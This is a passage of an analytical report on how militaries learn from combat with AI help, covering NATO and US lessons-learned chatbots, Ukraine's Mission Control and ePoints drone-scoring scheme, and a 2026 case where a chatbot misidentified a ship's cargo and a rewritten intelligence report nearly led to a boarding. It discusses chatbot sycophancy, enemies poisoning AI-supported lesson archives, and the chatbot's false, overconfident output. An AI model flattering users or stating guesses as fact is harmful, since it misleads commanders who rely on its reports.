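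Finally, the next brigade will use the camera only if somebody pays for it and adds it to training. Ryan wants lessons to inform ordinary decisions about money and personnel, instead of passing through a separate system that senior leaders can ignore. He also suggests fewer senior committees.

### How lessons-learned bodies work

Armed forces already have offices that collect lessons. The US Army's Center for Army Lessons Learned gathers observations from the force, looks for root causes, and publishes the results as handbooks and bulletins. It archives them in the Joint Lessons Learned Information System. It also takes emerging problems to a forum that works on solutions, such as new equipment, doctrine or training.

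NATO's Joint Analysis and Lessons Learned Centre (JALLC), in Portugal, does similar work for the alliance. JALLC (2025) describes the NATO Lessons Learned Portal as the central repository for observations and lessons. According to JALLC's *Key Issues and Trends* (2026), the centre analyses the portal's contents every year and reports on immediate problems and persistent trends.

Both bodies depend on people sending them observations. GAO, the US Congress's auditor, found that American organisations training Ukrainian forces had not consistently recorded their observations in the joint system. Pentagon policy required them to, but most of the orders governing the training omitted the requirement. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of DoD Efforts to Collect, and Integrate Observations* (2025) examined the Pentagon's use of lessons from Ukraine more broadly, but is classified,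 with no public version.

### Finding a lesson

AI has made the most progress in searching for lessons. JALLC's *The Explorer* (2025) describes how a new staff officer, Mustafa Ergin, spent about a month searching the portal for logistics lessons before an exercise and produced a short report. JALLC and NATO's communications agency have since built a prototype called JAI-RAT, which uses a language model to search a copy of the portal. It answered a question about lessons on maritime awareness in roughly three seconds, with about four paragraphs and a list of sources.

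The month and the three seconds are not directly comparable, because Ergin delivered a finished report, whereas JALLC admits that the tool's drafts need a fair amount of human work before an admiral or general would read them. The staff also asked the tool, for fun, whether NATO should operate battleships. It gave the useful answer that its sources held no specific information, but added the unhelpful advice that NATO should operate them if they contributed to its capabilities.

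JALLC does not report how many relevant lessons the tool misses. It could find out by asking the tool Ergin's question and comparing the documents it cites with those used in Ergin's report. For example, if the report drew on 40 documents and the tool cited only 28 of them, an officer who relied on the tool would miss 30 per cent of Ergin's sources.

Search tools can only find lessons that people have submitted. JAI-RAT's output noted a "dearth of lessons" on maritime subjects. NATO planners working on the alliance's long-term concept for warfare had already found a more important gap. The alliance's lessons covered the staffing and issuing of orders thoroughly, but contained very little on how a commander makes the right decision at the right time.

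The US Army's equivalent is Quick-Fire. *Transforming Lessons Learned* (Hillner, 2024), a page the Army has since updated, reports that by mid-2025 generative AI could answer questions from observations and doctrine, link to its sources, summarise videos and draft after-action reports.

The Army is also building Victor, which combines a forum where soldiers exchange advice with a chatbot that answers from their posts and cites them. IBTimes UK's *US Army Builds First AI Chatbot for Troops* relays an interview in which the officer in charge says brigades routinely repeat each other's mistakes because knowledge stays inside units. The U.S. Army's *US Army Combined Arms Command advances AI-powered knowledge platform, VICTOR* (2026) reports that a first group began testing Victor in August 2026 and gives autumn as the target for a wider launch. By September, according to MeriTalk's *Army Eyes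 Pre-Christmas Launch for ‘Victor’ AI Tool* (2026), the general responsible hoped to launch it before Christmas. He said, "I don't want to launch it where it disappoints," and wanted enough databases and simple access from soldiers' own phones first.

Semafor's *The US Army is developing its own chatbot* (2026) mentions experts who worry about sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users. This could defeat the purpose of a lessons tool. An engineer who asks why dawn is the best time to sweep for mines might get a well-sourced argument for dawn, even though the archive also holds a report of mines laid at ten.

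### Recommending a change

There is much less evidence that AI can work out what a force should do differently. Hillner says that software to identify patterns and recommend solutions is planned for early 2026, modelled on recommendation engines, fraud detection and predictive maintenance. These methods are promising for equipment, because an army has thousands of similar engines and soon learns which ones have broken down. An online shop similarly learns within minutes whether a customer bought what it recommended. The methods suit tactics less well, because a brigade may try a new way of sweeping a road only a few times before the enemy responds.

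Ukraine has far more data. *The military learning deficit in the West*, Ryan's 2026 paper, describes OCHI, a non-profit system that has gathered two million hours of video from more than 15,000 drone crews. Developers use the footage to train AI on tactics, target recognition and the effectiveness of weapons. Ryan links this investment to a rise in the effectiveness of drone strikes from 30–50 per cent to 80 per cent. But the gain comes from AI that guides the drone to its target, so although it shows that the footage can help to improve weapons, it is little evidence of whether AI can recommend better tactics.

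NATO and Ukraine are also testing such tools together. *The NATO-Ukraine Joint Analysis, Training and Education Centre*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, reports that Ukrainian forces received AI models in 2025 to test on real data, including models for assessing how well the forces direct their fire. A useful result would be a recommendation that a unit adopts and that works better than its old method.

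### Getting the change adopted

*The Quick and the Dead*, a March 2026 report by Clark, Crone and Patt for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, argues that military advantage increasingly comes from changes a whole force makes between battles. Its example is Ukraine's naval drones, whose operators and engineers kept revising hulls, payloads and software until a small force had denied Russia's fleet use of the open Black Sea.

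They think three barriers prevent American forces from doing the same. The people who fight are separate from the people who buy equipment, rules divide operations from intelligence, and budgets follow predicted requirements instead of current needs. Classification reviews add weeks, moving money adds months and formal approvals add years. If a force leaves these barriers in place, AI "simply thinks smarter or faster inside the same bottlenecks".

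How much this matters depends on the lesson. Here are two from the supply road, with invented times in days:

| Step | Sweep again at noon | Buy heat-sensing cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Report the lesson | 3 | 3 |
| Search for similar cases and write it up | 30 | 30 |
| Approve the change | 2 | 30 |
| Find money and buy equipment | 0 | 180 |
| Train the engineers | 1 | 21 |
| Total | 36 | 264 |
| Total if AI cuts the search to one day | 7 | 235 |

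AI shortens the first process by 81 per cent and the second by 11 per cent. According to Ryan's 2026 paper, small units in Ukraine change their tactics every one or two weeks, and larger formations every two or three months. At that pace, the noon sweep could reach the next brigade in time, but the cameras would arrive after the enemy had changed tactics. The Hudson argument is therefore strong for equipment and weaker for anything a commander can change with an order.

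AI could also shorten some of the other steps. *Army doctrine writers embrace AI to speed knowledge to the force* (Stenson, 2026) describes doctrine writers at Fort Leavenworth using it to produce doctrine faster. But faster drafting can leave the rest of the process unchanged. In *Solving The Wrong Problem* (2026), Major Daniel Bader recounts how an Army team won a 2025 competition with a tool that drafted evaluation plans. The tool worked well, but the workflow behind the plans stayed the same, and Bader came to doubt that the team had chosen the right problem.

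The fastest adoption that Ryan reports was in software. During Maven's first ten months of supporting Ukraine, its developers updated it more than 50 times, or more than once a week, though Ryan does not say how many of the updates helped. The developers could change the product without waiting for a factory or retraining an army.

Militaries sometimes fail to act on lessons they already know. In 2023 an attack hit a Russian A-50 radar aircraft on the ground near Minsk, about 200 kilometres from the front. In March 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, the US Air Force lost an E-3, an aircraft with the same role, that was parked in the open at a Saudi base. Ryan writes that the Americans had had years of warning. Western forces also watched Ukraine shoot down attack drones with interceptors costing between $1,000 and $5,000, but mostly kept buying systems such as Patriot,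 whose interceptors cost over $3 million each. The right lesson is easier to pick out in hindsight, and Ryan concedes that lessons from one war can be short-lived. But a better search engine would not have protected the E-3, because the US Air Force already knew of the danger.

### Failures that nobody reports

An archive can also mislead because units leave out their failures. Ryan's speech cites a 2022 study by the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, which found that the Russian army's culture "does not encourage honest reporting of failures". Commanders who seem to have failed usually lose their posts or face punishment. Ryan adds that units in peacetime have traditionally manipulated their readiness reports, so the problem is not only Russian.

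Suppose ten brigades try the heat-sensing camera, and it works for four and fails for six. All four successful brigades report their results, but only one of the other six does. The archive then shows four successes in five trials, or 80 per cent, when the true rate is 40 per cent. A chatbot that accurately summarised and cited every report would still give the next brigade bad advice.

AI could help expose the gap by comparing reports with records that the engineers do not control. If a brigade bought the cameras, reported nothing and kept losing as many trucks as before, the software could flag the brigade for an analyst to visit. The visit should not lead to punishment, or the next brigade will have a reason to alter its truck records too. Ryan's other four elements therefore depend on his first, a culture that accepts failure.

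### When the enemy supplies the lessons

Ryan also wants Western forces to interfere with how their enemies learn, which he calls "counter-adaptation". They would use deception to give the enemy a poorer picture of events, influence its ideas about what works, and corrupt the sources it learns from. They would also reinforce its bad habits, such as the fear of reporting failure.

In the worst case Ryan describes, an enemy corrupts a force's AI-supported learning process without anyone noticing, so that the force becomes steadily worse adapted. He gives no example of this having happened.

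An attacker could break into an archive and plant false reports. The plan to let soldiers use Victor from their personal phones would be convenient, but an intruder with a stolen account might be able to post invented advice. The chatbot's citations would help an investigator trace the post, but readers could not tell from them that it was false. Ryan recommends security protocols and basic cybersecurity training, which are sensible defences against such attacks.

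They would not stop an enemy who never touches the computers. On the supply road, the enemy could bury some mines carelessly so that the camera would find them. The engineers would file genuine reports of success, the archive would spread the lesson, and other brigades would give up their slower detectors. The enemy could then switch to mines that the camera cannot see.

The brigade could also sweep one randomly chosen stretch in ten with the old detectors. If these began to find mines that the camera had missed, the engineers would learn of the problem before a truck hit one. The check takes time every day and will usually find nothing, so a commander under pressure will want to drop it.

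### Israel before 7 October 2023

Accurate information is of little use if commanders dismiss it. When Hamas attacked southern Israel on 7 October 2023 and killed more than 1,200 people, it surprised an army with advanced intelligence technology. In his speech, Ryan cites critics who think the focus on AI was one reason for the surprise. They say officers ignored human analysts' warnings of an attack because algorithmic assessments had not reached the same conclusion.

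Ryan's source is a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, which NZ Herald reprinted. It describes how AI quickly refilled the army's list of targets in Gaza, so the bombing could continue without a break. One tool, Habsora ("the Gospel"), could generate hundreds of additional targets. The investigation also found that senior officers had argued for years before the attack about the quality of AI-produced intelligence.

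Habsora suggests what to strike. Its target lists would not show when Hamas meant to cross the border, so they gave no reason to disbelieve a warning. The investigation's finding about Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, is more relevant. According to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF increases use of AI for Hamas target acquisition as war continues* (2024), the emphasis on technology eroded a "culture of warning" in which even junior analysts could easily brief top commanders. Ynet adds that the unit had moved sharply towards engineering and technology jobs under its commander, Yossi Sariel. On this account, commanders had become harder for analysts to reach, which could weaken warnings even if the software never contradicted them.

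The best-known warnings failed because people rejected them. *La comisión estatal que Israel reclama ya se hizo en 1973* (2026), an opinion column in Diario Las Américas, recounts that Unit 8200 obtained a Hamas attack plan of about 40 pages in spring 2022. The plan included drone strikes on the border cameras, paragliders and 60 breaches in the fence. The division guarding Gaza considered the plan an ambition beyond Hamas's abilities. In July 2023 a veteran analyst reported that Hamas commandos had spent a day rehearsing the same operation. A colonel in the division replied that the scenario was "totally imaginary".

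The colonel's answer fitted a belief, common among politicians and generals, that Hamas now preferred economic stability to war. Israel had dismissed a warning before the Yom Kippur War of 1973 for a similar reason, and AI played no part then. But the plan also never reached the head of the army's operations division. It might have if analysts could still brief top commanders easily, so the claim about the culture of warning remains plausible. The claim that officers preferred an algorithm's answer has much weaker support. Ryan drops it in his 2026 paper and blames a lack of humility. He says Israel had substantial intelligence but was unwilling to take it seriously.

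The army told the Post that claims its AI endangers lives were "off the mark". It said the tools had reduced collateral damage and made a "human-led process" more accurate. The statement responds to critics of the bombing but does not address whether technology had weakened the warning system.

The army finished its own inquiries on 4 October 2026. JNS's *IDF chief says Oct. 7 probes concluded, vows larger military* (2026) reports that the chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, honoured a Unit 8200 warrant officer who had warned of a large surprise assault, and said the army must not permit "the suppression of critical thinking". In November, according to Al-Monitor's *Israeli lawmakers advance October 7 inquiry opposed by Netanyahu* (2026), a new parliament took a first step towards an independent state commission, which Benjamin Netanyahu had long opposed.

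A commission could ask whether any officer cited software when dismissing a warning, and how many people Unit 8200 had moved from studying Hamas to engineering. The answers would help in judging Israel's response. Ryan writes that the army rapidly approved new AI tools after the attack, and he treats this as an example of a crisis speeding up adaptation. But if part of the problem was that commanders had stopped hearing from their analysts, the tools would not have fixed that part.

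## Mission Control and combat points in Ukraine

Ryan wants battlefield data to shape ordinary decisions about money and equipment, and Ukraine has built something close to this for its drone crews. Under ePoints, which began as a trial in August 2024, units earn points for hits they can prove on video and exchange the points for more drones. Since January 2026, crews have also reported their flights, including failed ones, in Mission Control, a module of the military's DELTA software. In September 2026, soldiers entered more than 1.8 million mission results.

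### From a flight to a dashboard

LB.ua's *Міноборони* (2026) describes DELTA as a set of linked products that run on a laptop, tablet or phone, including a digital map, a messenger, live video and planning tools. The map draws on satellite images, radar, other sensors, GPS trackers and intercepted radio to show Russian forces. Mission Control adds a record of what Ukraine's own drones do.

Suppose a crew wants to hit a Russian supply truck 12 kilometres behind the front. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Mykhailo Fedorov signs order to launch Mission Control*, the crew enters the type of drone, the launch point, the route and the mission. Afterwards it adds the result, here a miss because jamming cut the video link. Within minutes, the flight appears on a dashboard with the battalion's other flights. The battalion commander sees that seven of the day's ten flights on that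 route failed and sends the next crew by another route. Brigade and corps commanders see the data for their own formations, and the General Staff and the ministry can also see this data.

The Mission Control module replaced two spreadsheet reports, numbered 5.31 and 5.32. A busy unit could spend several hours filling them in before sending them up the chain of command, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Two months since the launch of Mission Control within the DELTA ecosystem*. Crews still enter their flights, but they no longer have to compile the summaries. Mykhailo Fedorov, then the defence minister, was therefore not quite right when he said the new system generated all data automatically.

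Fedorov announced the launch of Mission Control on 23 January 2026. *Ukraine has deployed unified drone management system in two months* (Levytska, 2026) reports that it was operating in every corps by 26 March. Fedorov contrasted those two months with the years such a project usually takes, but RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine launches Mission Control drone system to digitize battlefield* (2026) notes that the system had already been in development for almost two years. Reaching every corps did not mean that every crew was using it. According to UA.News' *In September, Mission Control recorded more than 1.8 million mission results* (2026), the monthly total rose from about 196,000 early in the year to more than 1.8 million in September. Much of that growth probably reflects more reporting rather than more missions. By September, artillery units had joined, and air defence and army aviation were joining.

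### Counting the misses

The most useful new information is about failures. Deputy defence minister Yuriy Myronenko told Military Times that the ministry used to receive all kinds of information about successful kills but none about failures. Without data on failures, nobody can calculate the hit rate or the true cost of each hit. For example, if a drone costs $500 and one flight in five succeeds, each hit costs $2,500.

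By August the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine was publishing such costs. Its *Mission Control data* gives June averages of $3,032 per Russian casualty inflicted, $2,674 per piece of equipment hit and $1,487 per infrastructure target hit. It states that every dollar spent on strikes cost Russia nearly five dollars. The system also shows commanders which weapons each unit uses and how effectively, and where and how Ukrainian equipment is lost.

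A commander could use these figures to stop ordering a drone that rarely arrives. The five-to-one ratio is a poorer guide to choosing targets because it is based on what a target cost rather than what it does. Destroying a $100 radio relay adds almost nothing to the ratio, even if a Russian drone unit cannot fly without it. It is also unclear how the ratio accounts for soldiers. The ministry estimates that Russia spends about $65,000 on each soldier, which is 21 times the cost of inflicting a casualty.

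Crews have a reason to leave out their misses. Myronenko says that Mission Control data flow automatically into the ePoints ranking and that commanders can see which crews are effective. Video can support a claimed hit, but it can't reveal a miss that a crew never enters. The ministry could look for unrecorded misses by counting drones. If a battalion has received 500 single-use drones, has 100 in store and has recorded 330 flights, 70 are unaccounted for. Some may have broken or gone to a neighbouring unit, but a battalion with many missing drones probably has a lower hit rate than its dashboard shows.

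### Where AI comes in

Most of this is ordinary data processing. Reuters' interview with Danylo Tsvok, who heads the ministry's AI centre, gives the best account of where Ukraine does use AI. Hunder (2026), in *Ukraine’s defense AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare*, reports that AI flies some drones at targets, helps to plan operations and analyses data on Russian missile attacks. Combined with the ministry's own descriptions, the division of labour looks like this:

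| Task | Who or what does it |
|---|---|
| Flying drones to their targets | Mostly pilots, sometimes AI |
| Recording a flight and its result | The crew |
| Adding up flights, hits and costs | Ordinary data processing |
| Checking videos for points | Human analysts, as of 2025 |
| Rating drones for purchase | Automatic calculation from combat data |
| Planning operations | Officers, with some help from AI |
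| Recommending decisions at every level of command | AI, but only as a goal |

Mission Control mainly describes what happened. A commander can see that seven flights failed, for example, but has to work out why. Tsvok wants a single system that recommends decisions at every level, from frontline units to strategic command.

### How a hit becomes a drone

To earn points for a tank, a crew normally needs a video from the attacking drone as it closes in and another from a second drone showing the result. The unit uploads both to DELTA. In the BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points*, analysts in Kyiv describe checking thousands of claims a day and separating targets that crews hit from those they destroyed. The unit then chooses equipment on Brave1 Market, a government website. A state agency handles the contract, and the manufacturer delivers directly to the unit. According to Euromaidan Press'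 *Ukrainian drone operators get game-styled points for Russian kills*, a destroyed tank earned 40 points in 2025, and a Vampire, a drone that carries a 15-kilogram warhead, cost 43.

The full list of values is secret, and the public figures conflict. Brave1's director gave Janes the same 40 points for a tank, but a drone commander told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that a tank was worth only eight. The General Staff identifies which targets matter most, and the government changes the scheme's rules by amending a Cabinet resolution, as it did this December. Shevko (2025), in *Ukraine's drone war gets gamified*, describes heated monthly meetings at which the commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, and leading drone commanders argued over the values. One of those meetings led to the first change below:

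| Change | Reason given |
|---|---|
| 2025: a soldier rises from 2 points (3 in some accounts) to 6 | Crews chased vehicles while infantry got dangerously close |
| Later in 2025: a soldier rises from 6 to 12 | Russia pulled its equipment back and sent small infantry groups forward |
| March 2026: extra points for new ways of using unmanned systems | To find and spread effective tactics |
| April 2026: a drone operator is worth twice an infantryman | To kill operators before they launch |
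| December 2026: a jet-powered drone is worth five times a propeller-driven Shahed | To encourage use of new interceptors and gun turrets |

The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones* lists the last four changes but omits the reasons for some of them. It places the rise to 12 points in September 2025, though Shevko had already reported that value in June.

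### Doubling the price of a soldier

The published values show how a change can redirect effort. Suppose a crew has 20 drones. It needs all 20 to destroy one tank hidden well behind the front, but only five to kill a soldier near the trenches. The numbers of drones are invented, and the points are the official ones:

| Points for a soldier | 20 drones sent at a tank | 20 drones sent at infantry |
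|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 points | 8 points |
| 6 | 40 points | 24 points |
| 12 | 40 points | 48 points |

The crew earns more points by hunting tanks when each soldier is worth 6 points. When each soldier is worth 12, it earns more by hunting infantry and has enough points to get a Vampire drone, with 5 left over. The more rewarding target changes from tanks to infantry at 10 points per soldier, without anyone ordering the crew to do anything different.

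If a Russian drone operator hides in a cellar and takes 15 drones to kill, then at 24 points, twice the value of an infantryman, each drone sent at the operator earns 1.6 points, while each drone sent at infantry earns 2.4. The crew would earn more by attacking infantry unless the operator were worth more than 36 points. Whoever sets the values therefore needs to know how hard each target is to hit, which the ministry could not work out properly until it started recording misses.

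Real crews also follow orders and protect their friends, so points are only one influence on them. Points are also a fairly slow influence, because officials have changed the values every few months while, according to Ryan, small units in Ukraine change tactics every week or two. Points are probably better at moving effort from one kind of target to another than at spreading new ways of hitting a target.

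### What can be traced to the data

Two people interviewed in *Ukraine's "e-Points" Are Steering Drone Teams Towards Higher Value Targets* (Low, 2026) think the points have changed which targets crews attack. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone pilot who now analyses lessons for a drone regiment, told Business Insider that the points were "absolutely" having this effect. Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, said that crews used to focus on whatever was in front of them and now had a reason to attack barracks and trucks, some more than 100 kilometres behind the front. She treats the points as one of several causes, alongside new drones and better planning. Points alone would not be enough, because crews also need drones with the range to reach such distant targets.

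Fedorov told the BBC that the government could see motivation change when it changed the values, but the article gives no figures. With Mission Control, the ministry should be able to measure the effect by comparing the share of flights aimed at drone operators before and after April 2026, and the share aimed at a target whose value stayed constant. If only the first share rose, the points would be a likely cause.

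The official results are weaker evidence than they sound. UNITED24 Media, a government platform, reported in 2025 that confirmed kills had doubled since the scheme began. But more than 400 units joined over the same period, and each one that uploads videos adds to the confirmed total even if its crews have not improved. A Telegraph article in Low (2026) links the competition to a 31 per cent rise in Russian losses between November and December 2025. Losses tend to rise in autumn and winter anyway, because soldiers have less foliage to hide under.

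The effect on procurement is easier to trace. By September 2026 units had used the scheme to order more than 750,000 items, worth 51.9 billion hryvnias, and manufacturers had delivered nearly 40 billion hryvnias' worth. Scott Boston of the think tank RAND says that the military and industry can also see from these purchases which equipment is in demand. In early 2026 Fedorov signed an order that ties procurement more closely to combat data. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence changes approach to drone procurement*, the General Staff now lists the technical specifications it wants, without brand names, and a rating based on combat data determines which products to buy. Four-fifths of the money goes to drones with a proven record and the rest to new designs.

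This is a real change in how an army spends its money, but the rating could still rank the worse drone higher. Suppose drone A hits its target on 40 per cent of flights with experienced crews and 20 per cent with new ones, while drone B does better with both, at 45 and 25 per cent. If experienced crews fly 80 per cent of A's missions but only 20 per cent of B's, A's overall hit rate is 36 per cent and B's is 29, so a simple rating would favour A. Comparing crews of similar experience would fix this, and Mission Control may hold enough information to do it. The ministry does not say in its description whether the rating makes this adjustment.

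There is less evidence about tactics. The 7th Rapid Response Corps' *The Work of the “Apache” UAV Battalion* (2026) describes a drone battalion that records every flight and ends each day by discussing what worked and what didn't. The ministry makes a similar claim about the whole force. Both describe a sensible routine for single-loop learning, but neither names a tactic that changed because of it.

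The best evidence of deeper learning predates Mission Control. When crews chased armoured vehicles and let infantry come close, commanders recognised that the points were wrong and changed them. This was double-loop learning, because they revised the measure instead of telling crews to score more. The points data alone would not have revealed the problem, because a crew that destroyed three vehicles looked successful and no video showed the infantry it had ignored. According to Shevko, the change came out of an argument between people who knew the front.

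### What the points leave out

Other forms of score-chasing have been harder to stop. A soldier complained to the BBC that units spent too much time claiming each other's hits, and that some deliberately attacked vehicles that were already out of action. Al-Majdalani (2026), in *Gamified War in Ukraine*, sees this as an example of Goodhart's law and warns that crews may waste scarce weapons on duplicate kills. The essay does not measure how often this happens. Analysts in Kyiv can reject a second claim for the same tank only if they recognise it.

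Units may receive no points for missions that nobody can film. One pilot told Shevko that his regiment's missions 10 or 15 kilometres behind Russian lines did not count because no second drone could confirm them. Shevko also reports that some units kept intelligence from their neighbours, and that others left positions exposed by moving drones from quiet sectors to busy ones. Colonel Yuriy Fedorenko, who commands a drone regiment, blames selfish commanders, who he says are a minority. He describes two commanders who each insisted that the other take the credit for a disputed vehicle. He may be right that selfish commanders are few, but a scheme that relies on unselfishness will still fail in their units.

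The ministry has responded by also awarding points for reconnaissance, laying mines, moving supplies and evacuating the wounded. The Guardian's *Ukrainian computer game-style drone attack system goes ‘viral’* (2025) describes "Uber targeting", in which a reconnaissance unit marks a target on the map and earns points when another unit's drone hits it. This directly addresses the problem of withheld intelligence. It does less for a unit in a quiet sector, which has little to film even if its drones keep the sector quiet.

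A drone pilot interviewed by Shevko compares the scheme to football's Premier League, in which a club without money never catches up. New units often lack the drones they need to earn more. This is partly deliberate. UNITED24 Media wrote in 2025 that the project was about "supercharging the most effective teams" rather than dividing resources. But a ranking by total points reflects supply as well as skill. If one unit flies 1,000 drones for 2,000 points and another flies 200 for 600, the first ranks higher, although it earns 2 points per drone and the second earns 3. The next hundred drones might do more good with the second unit. Points had a limited effect on supply, at least in mid-2025, when many units got about a fifth of their drones through points and the rest from ordinary state supply and donations.

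Keeping all the data in one system creates a different kind of risk, because Russia would learn a great deal by breaking into it. Myronenko conceded to Military Times that a breach would probably be very bad, but said that a captured device exposes only its own pilot's data. He said the biggest risk was having almost a million people fighting without knowing which of their methods worked. This last point is a strong argument for collecting the data, but a weaker one for keeping it all in one system.

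### Fifty thousand casualties a month

Points reward events that last a few seconds, while the war's outcome depends on whether Russia can keep attacking. Fedorov's war plan tried to connect the two by setting targets of at least 50,000 Russian soldiers killed a month and 200 killed for each square kilometre Russia takes. Ma (2026) reports in *Ukraine uses business principles to maximize Russia’s casualties and economic costs* that RAND researchers Gian Gentile and Andrew Radin credit attrition with giving Ukraine the upper hand and believe it could break Russia's will to fight. They also credit Ukraine's training, organisation and drone industry, so their judgement is not specifically about points.

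The first target rests on the hypothesis that if Russia loses more soldiers than it recruits, its army should shrink and its attacks should weaken. Ukrainian officials counted more than 35,200 Russians killed or incapacitated in April 2026, well short of 50,000, but said it was the fifth month in a row that losses had exceeded recruitment. *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026), a Washington Post article in The Philadelphia Inquirer, also quotes the analyst Franz-Stefan Gady, who agrees that Russia is probably losing more men than it recruits but says its forces are not shrinking significantly. Both could be true if many of the wounded return. Emil Kastehelmi, of the Finnish group Black Bird, points out that the Ukrainian figures do not separate the wounded from the dead.

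Russian attacks have weakened since late 2025, as the hypothesis predicts. Michael Kofman of the Carnegie Endowment expects the losses to limit Russia's operations, but says "just killing Russian infantry" will not win the war. He stresses both the contest between the two sides' drone units and deeper strikes behind the front. The higher points for hitting Russian drone operators fit his emphasis on drone units, and the ministry's planned coefficient for distance would fit his emphasis on deeper strikes.

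Video makes Ukraine's count much harder to inflate than the body count in Vietnam was, but it does not show whether a death helped to hold a town. The second target comes closer to measuring effectiveness because it includes territory. If Russia loses 40,000 soldiers while taking 200 square kilometres, the ratio is 200 soldiers per square kilometre. The ratio doubles if Russia takes half as much ground for the same losses, or loses twice as many soldiers for the same ground. A commander would need to see both figures to know which had happened.

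### After Fedorov

President Volodymyr Zelensky dismissed Fedorov as defence minister on 15 July 2026, after Fedorov had spent six months in office (Livingstone, 2026, *Fedorov out as Ukraine’s defense minister in major government shake-up*). Fedorov accused Syrskyi of obstructing reform, which Syrskyi rejected. Hundreds of people protested against the dismissal. The next day, Zelensky named Yevhenii Khmara, the acting head of the security service, as acting defence minister and told him to continue the reforms (Mint, *Ukraine President names Yevhenii Khmara acting defence minister after Fedorov's dismissal*). Parliament later confirmed Khmara, who still led the ministry in early December.

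The policy has largely survived the change of minister. Mission Control was receiving about 230,000 reports a week when the ministry published its cost analysis in August, and its monthly total was still growing in September. The ministry has also added a trial module to DELTA for ordering supplies to frontline positions, and the module handled more than 10,000 deliveries in six weeks. Organisational learning has to outlast individuals, so this continuity is better evidence of it than the speed of the original launch, though five months is a short period to judge by.

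Late payments are a bigger threat to ePoints than the new minister has been. In September manufacturers complained that the state had not paid them for equipment they had already delivered. Interfax-Ukraine's *Defense ministry assures payment of all obligations to manufacturers under ePoints program* reports debts of 24 to 100 million hryvnias to individual firms. The ministry blamed the procedures for using a European Union loan and planned changes to the points system. According to Censor.NET's *Delayed e-Points payments to arms manufacturers* (2026), parliament's defence committee blamed the ministry for taking more than two and a half months to send a letter required by a new budget law. The ministry promised to pay, but guaranteed funding only until the end of the year. If manufacturers stop delivering, points will lose their value and crews will have less reason to pursue them.

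Germany is set to become the first NATO country to use DELTA, and Khmara signed a letter of intent with the German defence minister in Berlin. Mukhina (2026), in *Germany set to be first NATO country to use DELTA*, reports that Germany will adapt the software for its own forces but will not get Ukraine's combat data. Myronenko had said earlier that Ukraine never shares its raw operational data, though close partners can receive analyses of trends. German officers could therefore learn from Ukraine which drones had become less effective, but could not examine the failed flights to check why.

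## The Iran war of 2026: a false intelligence report and a school strike

Ukraine's commanders can learn from failed missions because crews record them. The US military has published almost nothing about two serious failures in its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. On the first day, American missiles killed more than 150 people at a school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. That spring, a chatbot's mistake nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship. Most public evidence about both failures comes from officials who spoke anonymously to journalists.

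### From a cargo list to aircraft in the air

CNN revealed the ship incident on 18 September. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, describe an intelligence report that circulated across the US military and stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* gives the sequence:

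1. US Special Operations Command Pacific, based in Hawaii, supplied intelligence on the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo.
2. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about it. The chatbot combined open sources with secret intercepted signals and wrongly identified the cargo.
3. The analyst used AI a second time, to turn the answer into an intelligence report in the standard format, and sent it out.
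4. The military prepared to intercept the ship. Armed personnel got ready to board, and aircraft took off.
5. Shortly before the operation, officials looked at the report more closely. They discovered that AI had helped to write it and that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong.

CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. That distinction may not matter much. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* reports that a former senior official told CNN the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". Neither the Pentagon nor the command in Hawaii answered CNN's questions.

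One source's claim that the report "almost started a war" is a guess about how China would have reacted, and Beijing might only have protested angrily. The evidence for the preparations is stronger, since CNN had four sources for the incident.

### Where the chatbot disappeared from view

The AI origin became invisible at the third step, when the claim entered a standard-format report. Until then, a colleague could have seen the answer on the analyst's screen and asked what the manifest actually listed. The report lacked that cue, and commanders are used to treating such documents as reliable. Officials had to discover AI's role, which suggests that the report did not disclose it.

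Rewriting can also remove doubt. The real cargo is unknown, but suppose the manifest lists forty vacuum pumps, which are used both to freeze-dry coffee and to enrich uranium. The chatbot answers that the pumps could be meant for enrichment. When asked to rewrite this in the style of an intelligence report, it writes that the ship is carrying enrichment components. A commander who reads that sentence can't tell that the cargo is vacuum pumps or that their purpose is uncertain.

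Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer, now directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution. She told Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from or to tell others how uncertain it was. AI, she says, makes it much easier to be confident and much harder to see the source. This seems right. The standard format would have hidden an analyst's wild guess just as well, but a chatbot can produce a fluent guess, with supporting detail, in seconds.

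Keating calls the incident a textbook example of automation bias. The term fits the analyst, who acted on a wrong output and apparently did not check it against the manifest. It fits the commanders less well, because they didn't know a machine was involved and trusted what looked like a colleague's work. Training them to be sceptical of AI would not have helped unless the report had been labelled as using AI output.

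### A late check on the cargo

The error was exposed by checking the finished report against the intelligence underneath it. The Indian Express credits more experienced analysts with this, while Keating writes that CNN's story leaves unclear how the error came to light. In either case it was found very late, and none of the accounts mentions a rule requiring the check, so a busier staff might have skipped it and had the ship boarded. Officials told CNN that the military and the intelligence agencies have no single set of rules for verifying AI-generated information before they use it in operations.

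An earlier check would have been more likely if reports had to quote the manifest next to any conclusion about the cargo, or to mark the sentences that rest on a model's answer. Either step would take a minute or two. Such marks would be less effective if every report had them, so the quotation is probably more useful.

A second source told CNN that similar false outputs had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence agencies. The errors that people discover may be mostly false alarms. If the chatbot had wrongly described real weapons components as harmless, the analyst would have had no alarming report to send, and nobody would have had a reason to recheck the manifest.

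### The school in Minab

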